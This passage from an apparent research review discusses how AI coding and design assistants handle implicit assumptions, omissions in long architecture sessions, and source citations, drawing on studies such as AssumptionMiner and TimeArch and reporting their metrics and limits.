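Models seldom ask clarifying questions unprompted. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) cites the HumanEvalComm benchmark, in which models given ambiguous or incomplete coding tasks usually wrote code instead of asking a question. The ClarifyGPT system asks about inconsistencies it finds between pieces of generated code, so it would miss a default that all of them share.

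AssumptionMiner lets the model write the code, then lists the assumptions in it. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code depends on it, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but change how the program behaves. For example, a model asked for a login system might write code that stores passwords with MD5, a weak method, and keeps sessions only in memory.

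For each assumption, the tool shows a description, alternatives and the lines of code involved. The developer can confirm the assumption or choose an alternative, such as bcrypt, a stronger password-hashing method. The tool then rewrites only the affected lines.

To test this, Wu assembled 180 short programming tasks with 676 assumptions, or about 3.8 per task. GPT-4o listed the assumptions, and two developers, including Wu, checked the list for 30 of the tasks. The best combination of open models reached an F1 score of 0.816, where 1 would mean finding every assumption on the list and adding no others.

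That score required only the right category, such as "error policy". F1 fell to 0.662 when the description also had to identify the same decision. The tool's list of assumptions sometimes included hallucinations, such as an assumption that login tokens expire after an hour when the code contained no expiry.

In an early comparison on 30 tasks, asking the model for questions before it wrote any code recovered fewer of these decisions (F1 of 0.37) than examining the finished code (0.59). The measure favours the second approach because the score is based on finding choices the model actually made, although a good question beforehand could still prevent a bad choice.

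Wu also measured what happens when someone changes an assumption:

| Way of making the change | Share of the code changed | Code that still compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Generate everything again | 54.9% | 100% |
| Ask the model to edit the whole file | 30.6% | 100% |
| AssumptionMiner | 24.4% | 83.3% |

Small edits are easier to review, but they can break code elsewhere that relied on the old choice. Wu didn't test whether the revised programs behaved as intended. A program also chose which assumption to change and what to replace it with, so the test doesn't show whether developers would notice the assumptions that matter.

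The benchmark uses coding tasks that average about 11 lines each. Only 13 of the 676 assumptions concern data storage or security, the two categories closest to architecture, and models were worse at identifying those. One system design choice can affect several services, so changing it would probably break more than a few lines.

### Omissions in long design sessions

An assistant can also leave out a fact that someone has already supplied. In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 follow attribute-driven design (ADD), a method in which architects address the most important requirements in several rounds. They gave the model a description of the method and a list of priorities. In the first prompt, they invited it to ask clarifying questions, and in a later one, they told it to pause for review after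 each step.

One of the resulting designs was for an event ticketing system. The model left out the cloud provider's identity service until the researchers reminded it, and it mostly left out a venue management system that was in the input. It used a layered structure for several components, then switched to a different style in the sixth round. It also proposed a service mesh, an extra layer for managing traffic between services, but dropped it when the researchers questioned its complexity.

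The model often continued without pausing and sometimes failed to add its decisions to the main architecture document. Cervantes and colleagues suspect that the programming tool didn't always pass the model all the relevant files. Asking the team more questions wouldn't help much with that problem, because the answers could also fail to reach the model.

Two professional architects then reviewed eight requirements. They agreed that two were fully met, four were partly met and one, recovery after a failure, was not met, but they disagreed about the eighth. The researchers had deliberately made few corrections to see what the model would produce largely on its own. The model is also old, and newer ones may lose less.

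Software can enforce a pause between design stages more reliably than a prompt can. *TimeArch* (Waseem, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design tool that saves assumptions and decisions in a database. The tool won't start the next stage until automatic checks pass and an architect approves the current one. Only the project team has evaluated it, and repeated runs on the same input sometimes gave different quality scores.

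### Reading, answering and checking sources

Stating every assumption could produce more text than anyone will read. At the rate in Wu's benchmark, 1,000 lines of code would contain about 355 assumptions, which would take almost six hours to read at one a minute. The real number might be lower, since the same assumption can recur throughout a program. AssumptionMiner rates the severity of each assumption, so a developer could start with the most important ones.

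A list of assumptions is much less useful if developers don't read it carefully. If the web shop's developer caught only 20% of wrong assumptions instead of 90%, the average time lost when the assistant states the number of retries would rise from 2.1 minutes to 5.9, almost the 6 minutes lost when it guesses silently. Too many questions could likewise remove the benefit of asking, because developers who approve requests without reading them may also answer questions without thinking.

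Links to sources help only if someone checks them. TimeArch has a panel that shows the passages it retrieved for each draft, but the evaluation didn't measure how often architects open it. Most respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey wanted citations, but that doesn't show how many would follow them. The passages in TimeArch's panel come from general architecture methods and standards, so they could support a generic proposal.

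Krijgsman and colleagues point out that a document can support a statement without having influenced the model's answer. An assistant might propose RabbitMQ by default and cite ADR 7 afterwards. By opening ADR 7, the team could verify that RabbitMQ is allowed, but not that the assistant had taken the rest of the record into account.

Provenance links can be useful even if nobody clicks them, because a program can follow them to find designs affected by a changed decision. The provenance graph proposed after the Microsoft survey would do this.
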